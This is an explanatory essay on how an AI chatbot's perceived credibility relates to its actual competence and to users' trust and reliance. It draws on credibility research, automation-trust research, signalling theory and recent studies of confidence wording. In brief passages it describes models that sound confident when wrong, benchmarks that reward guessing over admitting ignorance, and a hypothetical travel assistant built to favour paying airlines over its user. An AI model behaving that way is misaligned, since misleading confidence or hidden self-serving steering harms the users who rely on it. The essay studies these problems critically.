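# Perceived credibility of AI systems: how it signals competence and affects trust and reliance

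## What credibility, competence, trust and reliance mean

The perceived credibility of an AI system is how believable a person judges it to be. Psychologists have studied the credibility of speakers and newspapers since the mid-twentieth century, and engineers have separately studied why pilots, ships' officers and plant operators hand work over to automatic equipment or refuse to. Both lines of research apply to chatbots built on large language models (programs that produce text on almost any subject in reply to a typed request), because a chatbot is a source of claims and a machine that does work. Wu and Liang (2025) review credibility research on generative AI and examine the possible consequences of misplaced trust in its output.

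Suppose a man who takes tablets for high blood pressure catches a cold. The pharmacy is shut for the night, so he asks a chatbot whether he can safely take a decongestant. It gives a fluent, definite answer that he can, at the dose on the packet. He has no way to check this before morning, but the chatbot seems to him to know about drugs and to have no reason to mislead him. That impression is its credibility. Its competence is whether it in fact gets such questions right. If he comes to feel that the chatbot will help him through the night safely, he trusts it. If he takes the decongestant on its advice, he relies on it. Credibility, trust and reliance are facts about the man, and they may not match the competence of the system.

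### Credibility and competence

Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, define credibility as believability. It is a perceived quality, so a computer's credibility is someone's evaluation of it. That evaluation has two main parts, which are perceived expertise (how knowledgeable, experienced and competent a source seems) and perceived honesty (how truthful, unbiased and well-intentioned it seems). The division goes back to 1953, when Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley distinguished a communicator's "expertness" from the audience's confidence that the communicator intends to say what is valid.

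*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) shows how far credibility can vary while the text stays the same. Yale students read short articles on four questions of the day, with the same text attributed to different sources. One article discussed whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built. Some students were told it was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others that it was from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. Across the four topics, opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was credible and 6.6% when it was not. The students took in about the same amount either way, with 84.0% and 81.5% of factual questions right. The overall difference in opinion change is large for a change of name, but the main analysis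 covers only 61 students, and on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist moved slightly more of them than *Fortune* magazine did.

Competence is how well a system performs a given task. Researchers measure it by testing the system, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the system. It can vary from task to task, so a chatbot may be good at explaining what a decongestant does but bad at identifying which other drugs the decongestant interacts with. Credibility researchers mostly use "expertise" to mean perceived competence.

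"Trustworthiness" is more confusing because researchers use it in two senses. Tseng and Fogg use it for an impression, described above as perceived honesty. In *Trust in automation*, the engineers Lee and See (2004) use it for a property of the machine. They call automation trustworthy when it performs efficiently and reliably, and their diagram of trust has the word in brackets after "automation capability". A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily mistake a finding about impressions for a finding about performance. From here on, trustworthiness means the actual properties that make a system deserve trust for a given task.

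### From belief to reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help achieve one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. They settled on this definition after reviewing work on trust between people by psychologists, sociologists and organisation theorists, who disagreed about what kind of thing trust is. Some treated it as an expectation about how another person will act. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most widely used, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Others used the word for the state of risk a person is in once they depend on someone.

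The definition of trust as an attitude is based on a framework by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this framework, people form beliefs from experience and available information. An attitude is a partly emotional evaluation of those beliefs. It leads to an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Separating the two matters because workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also affect what an operator does. A researcher who defines trust as the act of switching on the autopilot will therefore attribute the effects of a heavy workload to trust.

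Perceived credibility is a belief. The man with the cold believes that the chatbot knows about drugs and is honest with him, so he feels comfortable depending on it, decides to follow its advice and takes the decongestant. Lee and See come close to saying this. In a table of what earlier writers thought trust was based on, they match Hovland, Janis and Kelley's expertise to a system's performance and "motivation to lie" to its purpose. Trust can also be based on an understanding of how the system works, which has no counterpart in either half of credibility. So a person may find a system credible and still have other grounds for trusting it or not.

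Trust can also affect perceived credibility. Lee and See hold that trust, once formed, influences which information a person selects and how they interpret it, so someone who already trusts a chatbot is apt to find its next answer believable. In their multidisciplinary review *Credibility*, Rieh and Danielson (2007) observe that credibility may or may not lead to trusting behaviour. They also cite Tseng and Fogg's point that people who talk of trusting some information or believing some output are usually talking about credibility, whereas trust in the strict sense concerns whether one can depend on something.

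### Where the notions come apart

Hardly anyone wonders whether a pocket calculator is credible. Tseng and Fogg list it among the cases where credibility does not matter, because its users do not recognise that it could be biased or incompetent. People rely on calculators completely, but it is less clear that they trust them. Trust on Lee and See's definition needs uncertainty, and a person who feels none has no occasion for it, so this looks like reliance without trust. (One could also call it trust so settled that it never shows. I doubt much hangs on the choice.)

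But the exemption depends on whether the user recognises that the device could be wrong, not on how good the device is. Someone who treats a chatbot like a calculator and never considers that possibility has made no judgement about its credibility. A researcher who then asks him to rate its credibility will partly create the judgement that the question was supposed to measure.

People can also trust automation without relying on it. In Lee and See's example, an operator trusts the automation and intends to use it but does not have time to engage it. Another operator may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Measuring trust by how often the automation is used would wrongly classify both operators as distrustful.

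People also rely on systems they distrust. Lee and See cite a driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, together with low self-confidence, put drivers in a double bind and increased their workload. A driver who trusts their own judgement even less than the sign may well obey the sign. Rieh and Danielson describe a 1997 study in which Lerch, Prietula and Kulik compared human advisers with expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a problem. Participants had less confidence in expert systems as a class, but agreed with particular ones more than with people when the researchers described those systems as more reliable. People can also follow a computer to avoid responsibility, whether or not they believe it is right. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, one worker whom Shoshana Zuboff interviewed for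 *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) reasoned that anyone who followed the computer's instructions was not responsible for the result.

People can see an adviser as highly expert but not honest if it has a motive to mislead them. Tseng and Fogg give the example of a travellers' information kiosk that covers only the restaurants that pay its owner. Every entry may be accurate, but a traveller who learns of the arrangement can stop believing the kiosk's recommendations while still thinking it well informed. The Yale students probably saw *Pravda* in a similar way, but Hovland and Weiss asked them only how trustworthy each source was, so we cannot tell whether they thought it ill-informed or dishonest.

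The kiosk also shows why trustworthiness has to cover more than ability, because it has the information to serve the traveller but is designed to serve somebody else. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so judging a chatbot's honesty means at least partly judging the company that built it.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means relying on a system when one should not, and underreliance means not relying on it when one should. Automation researchers usually call these "misuse" and "disuse". Lee and See, who take the terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), illustrate misuse with a cruise ship and disuse with paper mills.

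The passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's satellite positioning (GPS) receiver separated about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed alone. The autopilot was not programmed to handle the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The crew did not notice for more than 34 hours (Lee and See give 24), until the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

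The officers had plenty of cues that the GPS position was wrong. The receiver's display carried a code for dead reckoning, an independent radio navigation system showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the intended route. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's estimate. After the cable failed, both figures came from the same heading and speed instruments, so the alarm could not sound. The man with the cold makes a similar mistake if he asks the chatbot whether it is sure, because he is checking its answer against another answer from the same source.

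The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first, followed by inadequate training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. That officer had learned the system by reading manuals and watching colleagues, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, and probably had very little experience of malfunctions. The officers had reason to trust the GPS, which had been reliable for three and a half years before it failed on this voyage. The investigators thought the officers may have concluded from that record that they no longer needed a second source.

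There is less evidence from the paper mills. Lee and See, drawing on Zuboff's fieldwork, report that some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits, but they give no figures comparing the controllers with manual control. They also quote an operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable "being away from these sights and smells". That operator had lost evidence about the boiler, so some of the reluctance to depend on computers may have been justified.

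A bad outcome does not by itself prove overreliance. Lee and See note that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some of the results will be wrong. If a source is right 99 times in 100 and the alternatives are worse, someone who follows it and gets a wrong answer has been unlucky. Whether they relied on it too much depends on what the system can do, which is why Lee and See care about calibration, the match between trust and capability.

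Tseng and Fogg have a parallel pair of terms for mistakes of belief. A user makes a "gullibility error" by finding a product credible when it is not, and an "incredulity error" by rejecting information that might have been useful. (They must mean a product that does not deserve belief, since they hold that credibility exists only in the perceiver.) Gullibility tends to produce overreliance and incredulity underreliance, but neither has to. The man may believe a wrong answer but fall asleep before acting on it, which is gullibility without reliance. He may also doubt a poor answer and take the decongestant anyway because he cannot breathe, in which case he has overrelied without being gullible.

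Experts as well as novices can rely too much on a system, so Tseng and Fogg oversimplify when they associate gullibility with people who lack expertise in the subject and incredulity with experts. In a 1991 study that Rieh and Danielson describe, petroleum engineers worked with an expert system that suggested erroneous models for a problem about well pressure, and both novices and experts relied on them. The novices were also more confident in their decisions than people who had reached wrong conclusions by conventional methods, so the system had affected their beliefs as well as their behaviour.

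## When an impression of credibility is evidence of competence

A person who relies on a chatbot because it seems credible is making an inference, even if they never put it into words. For the man with the cold, it would go like this:

1. The chatbot shows cues, such as a fluent answer, a definite tone and a well-known name, that make it seem credible.
2. Those cues go with competence, so answers that come with them are right more often than answers that don't.
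3. Competence that the chatbot has shown elsewhere carries over to this question, which is whether someone with high blood pressure can take a decongestant.
4. The chatbot's competence will serve his goals and not somebody else's.

So he may rely on the answer.

Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. A chatbot can be fluent but wrong. It can be right about colds but wrong about blood pressure, or right about both but designed to sell one brand of tablet.

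No single source gives the whole argument. Lee and See theorise trust and mention credibility only briefly, mainly to observe that it often depends on surface features with "no obvious link to the true capabilities of the system". That is a reason to doubt that cues go with competence, but Lee and See do not work out when the two do go together. Their work is closer to the idea that competence may not carry over, since they ask how far people attach trust to a particular function, and to the premise about goals, which they discuss under the heading of purpose. The first premise comes from credibility research. For the second, later writers on AI have borrowed from the psychology of perception and the economics of signalling.

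### Four sources of credibility

In *Credibility and Computing Technology*, Tseng and Fogg distinguish four types of credibility by where the impression comes from. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a class of people or things. Someone who thinks of computers as impartial will give a chatbot's answer some credit before reading it. Tseng and Fogg found no solid evidence that people find computers more credible than human experts, and some studies suggested the opposite, although earlier researchers had written of the computer's "aura of objectivity" and "superior wisdom". Assumptions can also make people sceptical from the start, for example if they have heard that chatbots invent references.

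Reputed credibility comes from what third parties report, such as a friend's recommendation or a published test. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) is a survey of people who review proposed code changes. When an AI system had written the change, 32.3% of reviewers said the tool's reputation influenced their initial trust, and 57.5% said the expertise of the person prompting it did. Many reviewers therefore judged the AI's work partly by its user's reputation.

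Surface credibility comes from simple inspection. A chatbot's reply may seem credible because the spelling is perfect and the paragraphs have neat headings. Experienced credibility comes from first-hand use, such as when a programmer has run a coding assistant's code for six months and most of it has worked. Tseng and Fogg suggest that experienced credibility may be the most complex type because it changes over time.

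### What users infer from credibility

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For the decongestant question, performance would be the chatbot's record on drug interactions. Process would be whether it consulted a drug database or composed the answer without one, and purpose would include whether the company meant it to give medical advice.

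People also infer one basis of trust from another. They may watch a machine perform well and conclude that its method is sound, or read what it is for and expect it to perform well. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which operators began with high trust because they had read a description of the automation's purpose. Muir had earlier predicted the opposite order, with trust starting from observed reliability and ending in faith. Lee and See conclude that trust develops in no fixed order and depends on what information is available. A new chatbot user usually knows what the chatbot is for but has no record of its performance, so their trust probably starts from purpose too, and trust with only one basis tends to be volatile.

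The information can lead to trust by three routes. On the analytic route, a person weighs evidence about the system and estimates how likely it is to do what they want. On the analogical route, they put the system in a category and trust it as they trust the category. People trust an engineer they know nothing about in this way, because they know that engineers are trained and regulated. Gossip also works by analogy. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. On the affective route, trust depends on feelings, such as ease with a familiar voice or alarm at a strange answer. Lee and See think that feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse.

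The four-premise argument belongs to the analytic route. Lee and See warn that analytic accounts may establish how much trust is warranted without describing how trust develops, because they overstate people's capacity to calculate. So the argument is a standard for judging reliance, and few users will have reasoned through it. Someone who uses a rule of thumb can still meet the standard. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call such a rule "founded" when past experience or the circumstances support it. Trusting a system because a competent regulator has audited it may be a founded rule. They consider it generally unfounded to assume that a system is capable because it offers explanations.

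Neither Tseng and Fogg nor Lee and See connect the types of credibility to the bases of trust, but the definitions suggest how the two are related.

| Type of credibility | Basis of trust it mostly feeds | Usual route | When it is good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed | Purpose and process: what such machines are for and how they work | Analogical | The system is typical of its class |
| Reputed | Performance at second hand, or purpose if the reputation is the maker's | Analogical | The third party tested it on similar tasks |
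| Surface | Performance, or purpose if the tone is friendly | Affective, sometimes analogical | A poor system could not easily look or sound the same |
| Experienced | Performance, and process by inference | Analytic and affective | The user could tell right answers from wrong ones |

Unlike the other types of credibility, surface credibility doesn't start from any information about what this system, or others of its kind, have done. A user who takes good presentation as a sign of good performance has seen no performance apart from the writing itself.

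### Cues as a lens

A person's character is hidden, so others infer it from what they can see. For example, they conclude that someone who wears colourful clothes and talks a lot is extraverted. In the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of perception, an observer sees a hidden property only through a set of imperfect cues. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to machines in its Trustworthiness Assessment Model, where cues connect a system's actual trustworthiness to the user's perception of it.

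In this model, the accuracy of the perception depends on four things, which Schlicker and colleagues take from David Funder's work on how people judge personality. A cue has to be relevant, meaning that it is associated with the hidden property. (When the property is competence, this is the cue's validity.) The cue also has to be available to the user, who has to detect it and give it the right weight. A system's results on the task are highly relevant, whereas the popularity of its brand is less so. Human-likeness may be irrelevant, since a designer can give any system a human manner whatever its abilities. The quality of the training data is relevant but often unavailable. If the developer publishes this information behind an inconspicuous link, it is available, but users may not detect it. Users who find the results of large-scale tests may give them less weight than a handful of their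 own experiences.

A failure at any of the four points is enough to mislead someone. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a relevant cue available, the code for dead reckoning on the GPS display, but they either did not detect it or did not use it. The man with the cold easily detects the chatbot's definite tone and gives it a lot of weight, but the tone's relevance is doubtful. He needs the chatbot's error rate on drug interactions, which nobody has shown him.

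Schlicker and colleagues also define actual trustworthiness relative to the user's standards. A novice who wants a system to do better than they could alone may rightly find 85% accuracy sufficient, while an expert might need 95%. The same chatbot could therefore deserve the man's trust but not his pharmacist's.

Some cues, such as certificates, reviews and a colleague's praise, come from other people's assessments of the system. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues, and reputed credibility spreads through them. They save the user from having to test the system, but they reflect the assessor's standards and mistakes. Some are fraudulent, as Volkswagen's emissions data were. If ten colleagues repeat praise they got from the same advertisement, the user learns little more from all ten than from one.

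According to Schlicker and colleagues, earlier models included the user's perception of trustworthiness but did not explain how people form that perception from the system's actual trustworthiness. This slightly understates the work of Lee and See, who plot trust against capability and discuss at length how displays affect trust. But the lens model explains what makes a displayed feature good evidence, and Lee and See do not. The lens model is conceptual, though, so the relevance of any given cue has to be measured.

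### How far a cue should change a user's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows what a cue is worth. Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of drug questions right. It uses a confident tone in 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 70 are right, and 63 of those sound confident. The other 30 are wrong, and 24 of those sound confident too. A user who gets a confident answer therefore has one of 87 answers, of which 63 are right:

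P(right, given a confident tone) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.63 / 0.87 ≈ 72%

The user should have been 70% sure before noticing the tone, so the tone is worth about two percentage points.

Another cue, such as a cited leaflet that turns out to contain the claim, might appear on 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. If 70% of all answers are right, the same calculation puts the chance that an answer with this cue is right at 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or 87.5%.

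Both cues appear on 90% of right answers and differ only in how often they appear on wrong ones. A cue's usefulness depends on the ratio of the first rate to the second, which is 1.125 for the confident tone and 3 for the better cue. A cue with a ratio of 1 would be worthless. The rate on wrong answers is harder for users to observe, because someone who can't check an answer doesn't know that it is wrong. Noticing only that the chatbot's good answers nearly always sound confident is almost no help in judging whether a confident answer is right.

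The absence of a cue can be more informative than its presence. In the same example, the chatbot sounds hesitant in 7 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so a hesitant answer is only 54% likely to be right. If the better cue is missing, the figure falls to 25%. So the man should treat a hesitant reply as a warning, even though a confident one should hardly reassure him.

Combining weak cues does not help much either. Three cues as weak as the confident tone would raise 70% to about 77% if they were independent. Fluency, assurance and tidy layout probably aren't independent in a chatbot, because the same training produces all three, so their combined effect should be smaller.

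Measurements of stated confidence suggest that real cues can be as weak as the one in this example. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear difference in general between the confidence models gave to correct and incorrect answers. For *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six models to pick out a teenager's answer. In five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to being correct or higher when the model was wrong. The second study covers one narrow task, and both used numerical ratings of confidence, which may not behave like tone. Still, they show that a user cannot assume a ratio well above 1.

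The validity of a cue also differs between systems. For example, the fact that a chatbot answered a question is good evidence that it has the information if it declines when it doesn't, but no evidence if it always answers. On a knowledge test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, meaning they seldom give a wrong answer when they could have declined. Willingness to decline isn't competence, however. In an earlier version of the company's ranking, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, was the very small MiniCPM5-1B, presumably because it declined most of the questions.

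### Why cheap signals stop working

Signalling theory explains why a cue can stop being informative. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can learn anything from an applicant's education if the applicant chooses how much to get. He argued that a signal distinguishes good applicants from bad only if it is easier for the good ones to get. If it is equally easy for everybody, everybody will make the same choice and the employer will learn nothing.

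In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not make anyone more productive. Each unit of it costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets 1.5 units is left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would have without it. A more productive worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive workers get educated, and the employer is correct to believe that educated workers are more productive. The same holds for any threshold between 1 and 2.

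If education became as cheap for the less productive workers as for the others, everyone would end up with 1.25 by getting educated. Everyone would therefore do it, and the employer could no longer use the certificate to identify the more productive workers.

Fluent, definite prose about medicine used to meet Spence's condition fairly well. A pharmacist can write three clear paragraphs on decongestants in a few minutes, whereas someone who knows nothing about drugs would need hours and probably still make a mistake that revealed their ignorance. A language model can produce three clear paragraphs just as quickly and easily when they are wrong as when they are right.

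Sounding sure has also become easy. People expect each other to say only what they believe or have evidence for, and a speaker who is confidently wrong can lose their reputation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites research in which people judged witnesses by the confidence they expressed, even when the testimony contained contradictions, and suggests that AI output may be compelling for the same reason. But a model's confident wording comes partly from training that rewards responses people like, rather than from an intention to be truthful. Testing may also encourage it. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), researchers examined ten widely used AI tests and classed nine as giving no credit for "I don't know". A developer gets a better score on such a test from a model that guesses.

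In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how a signal of competence lost its value on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before such models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring took effort and predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully, so employers had good reason to value it. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted success among the workers hired, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

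Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These effects are large partly because employers had little else to judge by. Visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the platform accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. The study concerns the competence of people, not AI systems, but a chatbot user is in much the same position as the employer, reading text that takes no effort to polish.

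The employers on Freelancer.com adjusted, perhaps because they hired repeatedly and saw the results. Other readers seem slower to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) lists three qualities that make a signal seem costly: it is hard to fake, others can verify it, and the sender sacrifices something to send it. Generative AI may undermine all three in written messages, yet people continue to form overly positive impressions of the senders. In lens model terms, the cue's utilisation has not fallen along with its relevance.

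Liao and Sundar draw on signalling theory to propose that the industry favour "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation, outside certification and a record of successful audits. They recognise that the expense could shut out small companies. A more basic difficulty is that Spence's condition requires a cue to be more expensive for the maker of a poor system than for the maker of a good one, so expense alone isn't enough. They say a user-friendly visual explanation costs more than an accuracy figure, but a rich company could add a handsome explanation to a bad model, whereas it could not honestly report high accuracy for one. An audit helps if bad systems fail it, whatever its price. For the same reason, a program that passes its tests is better evidence of competence than an elegant description of the program.

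### From other tasks to this one

Cues to an AI system's competence that are hard to fake usually come from tasks other than the user's current one. A published test covers the testers' questions, a friend's recommendation is based on the friend's questions, and a user's own experience is based on questions they asked before. The wording and presentation of an answer relate to the current question, but they are the easiest cues to fake. Users therefore often have to choose between good evidence about other tasks and poor evidence about the current one.

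Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because one kind of ability may make it easier to acquire while another does not. Similarly, well-organised prose from a chatbot may be fair evidence that it can edit a letter but no evidence that it can check a drug interaction. Where knowledge matters, Artificial Analysis advises choosing models by the demands of the use rather than by general performance.

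Averages can also hide differences within what looks like a single task. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a system that classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. For a patient who requires 90% accuracy, the system is good enough if their skin is light but not if it is dark. If the publicity gives only an overall figure, the patient cannot tell whether the system meets their standard.

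In the earlier example, the chatbot got 70% of such questions right, and the cue raised the probability that its answer was right to 87.5%. If the chatbot gets only 30% right on questions about combining drugs, and the cue is just as valid there, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 56%. A user who has had good answers on easier questions will start with too high an estimate, so even a valid cue will leave them much too confident.

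People do not always generalise in this way. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant with either one function or three. Those who saw three functions rated the assistant as more multifunctional, but the number of functions shown had no other reliable effect among the six outcomes tested.

### Whose goals the competence serves

A system can be good at the task in question and still work against the person using it. Lee and See cover this possibility under purpose, which for them includes both whether people use the automation as its designers intended and whether it is well disposed towards the user. They compare the second to benevolence between people. A traveller who uses the kiosk with the paid-for restaurant listings to choose a restaurant is using it as its designers intended, but the kiosk still fails on benevolence.

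Benevolence is hard to attribute to a machine because loyalty and goodwill require intentions, and a machine has none. Lee and See regard this as a fundamental challenge in applying research on trust between people to automation. They reply that automation embodies its designers' intentions, so users can ask whether those intentions favour them without imagining that the machine wishes them well.

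This reply works well for the kiosk, whose owner decided what it would list, but less well for a language model. Developers train a language model on examples rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, so it may not behave as they intended. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) gives the example of a medical assistant trained on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses. Its advice is likely to sound compelling but be unsafe, even if its developers meant only to help. A company's good intentions are evidence about its assistant only if the company also has the skill to carry them out.

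Manzini and colleagues, who all worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, therefore argue that trust in an assistant is justified only if it is both competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. They apply both requirements to developers too, who need the ability to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to do so. In their main example, designers have made an assistant more likely to choose airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access, while the user thinks of it as something like a trusted friend who books holidays to suit them. The assistant may be excellent at finding and booking flights, so every cue of competence could be accurate and the user would still be wrong to rely on it for the best deal.

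Some philosophers argue that it is a "category error" to speak of trusting a machine, and that people can only rely on one. Manzini and colleagues agree that an AI system has no motives or commitments and cannot literally betray anybody. But they point out that people experience these relationships as trust even when they know they are dealing with a machine, which makes them vulnerable to whoever controls it. People who merely rely on a machine also suppose that it is predictable, and AI systems often aren't. Whichever word is correct, the man with the cold still needs to know whether the chatbot, or the company behind it, has some reason to recommend one product over another.

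The developers know what the system optimises for, but the user doesn't. The cue most readily available to the user is a friendly manner, which may influence him even though it is no harder to give to a self-serving system than to an honest one. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, people who saw the assistant as more human-like also tended to see it as more benevolent, even after the researchers controlled for how intelligent it seemed. People gave these ratings at the same time, so the correlation does not show that the human-likeness caused the belief.

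Manzini and colleagues want users to have evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight. They also describe a philosophical view that people should not depend on trust when the other party's motives are hidden and its interests may conflict with theirs, and should instead ask for assurances and guarantees that make trust less necessary. For example, patients can rely on a hospital without knowing anything about its staff's character, because professional rules and the law give the staff reasons to treat them properly.

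A user's experience with an assistant is a poor substitute for such guarantees, because a competent assistant can serve its maker's interests without visibly failing. A user will notice a clumsy booking and go elsewhere, but will probably be satisfied with a pleasant flight that cost £40 more than the best alternative, and trust the assistant with the next holiday.

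## Which cues make language models seem competent

Researchers can test whether a cue sways people by changing only that cue. They might give a chatbot a friendlier greeting or a grander job title, then see whether people rate it as more competent or rely on it more. Such an experiment usually can't show whether the cue is a valid sign of accuracy, because the researchers choose which answers it accompanies. If both versions of the chatbot give the same answers, the cue carries no information about accuracy, and any extra reliance it produces is unwarranted. To find out whether the cue is informative elsewhere, researchers have to count how often it accompanies right and wrong answers from real systems, and few have done so.

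### Sounding sure

How certain an answer sounds can strongly affect how much people rely on it. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a trivia game. Players saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…". They never saw the answer. They could rely on the agent, which won points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing. The opening words were phrases that nine language models of the time had often produced.

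Zhou and colleagues ran three experiments with fifty people each. In one, the questions covered five subjects. For law questions, participants relied on 83.3% of the replies that expressed certainty, 49.6% of those that expressed moderate confidence ("I believe it's…") and 7.3% of those that expressed uncertainty ("It could be…"). The pattern was similar in the other subjects. The researchers left out plain statements such as "The answer is…" because people in earlier work had rarely overridden them.

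Such a large swing isn't necessarily a mistake. If a right answer wins as many points as a wrong one loses, a player should rely on the agent whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so a small change in belief can reverse the choice. But a player should rely on the chatbot in the earlier example of Bayes' rule whether it sounds confident (right 72% of the time) or hesitant (right 54% of the time). Whether the real players were too easily swayed depends on the validity of the phrases. The experiment could not measure this because the researchers assigned the phrases to the questions. The players also had only the phrasing to judge by, and someone who can see the whole answer and knows a little about the subject probably gives it less weight.

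How much people rely on an expression of confidence can depend on how confident the agent usually sounds. In another of the experiments, players answered the same 30 geography questions with each of two agents. One was always either certain or moderately sure, and the other was always either moderately sure or unsure. Players relied on a moderately sure reply about five percentage points more often when it came from the less confident agent. Yet they rated that agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the other, and 39.8% were willing to work with it again, against 74%. So a person can think less of a system overall and still rely more on a particular answer from it. This makes sense with a cautious colleague, whose "pretty sure" is a better sign of being right than a boastful colleague's, but with a language model it makes sense only if the model sounds surer when it is more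 often right.

Players also relied more on the same phrases when the subject was mathematical. They accepted 58.5% of replies expressing moderate confidence in college mathematics and 59.8% in algebra, but between 49.6% and 52.7% in philosophy, religion and law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation, which would be a case of presumed credibility. They find this ironic because a chat model continues text and does not calculate. But how a model produces its answers does not show how often they are right, and the experiment did not compare models' accuracy in mathematics and law.

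Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated the experiment on subject areas with language models as the players. The models were poor substitutes for people, but this is not evidence against the original findings. The smallest model never relied on the agent, another relied on most replies however unsure they sounded, and even the best differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Wang and Hu's analysis of the human figures is more useful. They made 30 comparisons between two subjects at the same level of certainty and could distinguish only eight from chance, all between mathematics or algebra and one of the other three subjects. Each subject also had its own agent, so it is unclear whether players were responding to the questions or to the agents.

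Confident wording would be a good cue if models used it mainly when they were right. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and researchers can treat these as a measure of its internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared this internal confidence with people's confidence in the same answers after reading the model's explanations. The study assessed both for calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, and for discrimination, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

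When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence in the answers tracked accuracy less well than the models' internal confidence did, on both calibration and discrimination. The internal confidence therefore contained usable information about which answers to doubt, but the default wording did not convey it. Steyvers and colleagues then selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence in each answer. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people's calibration generally remained worse than the models'. The evidence on discrimination was much stronger in two versions of the experiment (with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, over 100) than in the third (6.48). The researchers applied their matching rule to judgements people had already made, so it is less clear how users would adapt to a chatbot that always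 worded its explanations this way.

### Explanations and sources

A chatbot usually supports its answer with a few sentences of detail. The same model generates this detail, which need not reveal how it arrived at the answer. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first had people think aloud while using a language model, and found that explanations, inconsistencies within explanations, and sources affected reliance on its responses. They then varied these features in a large preregistered experiment in which people answered factual questions with a model's help.

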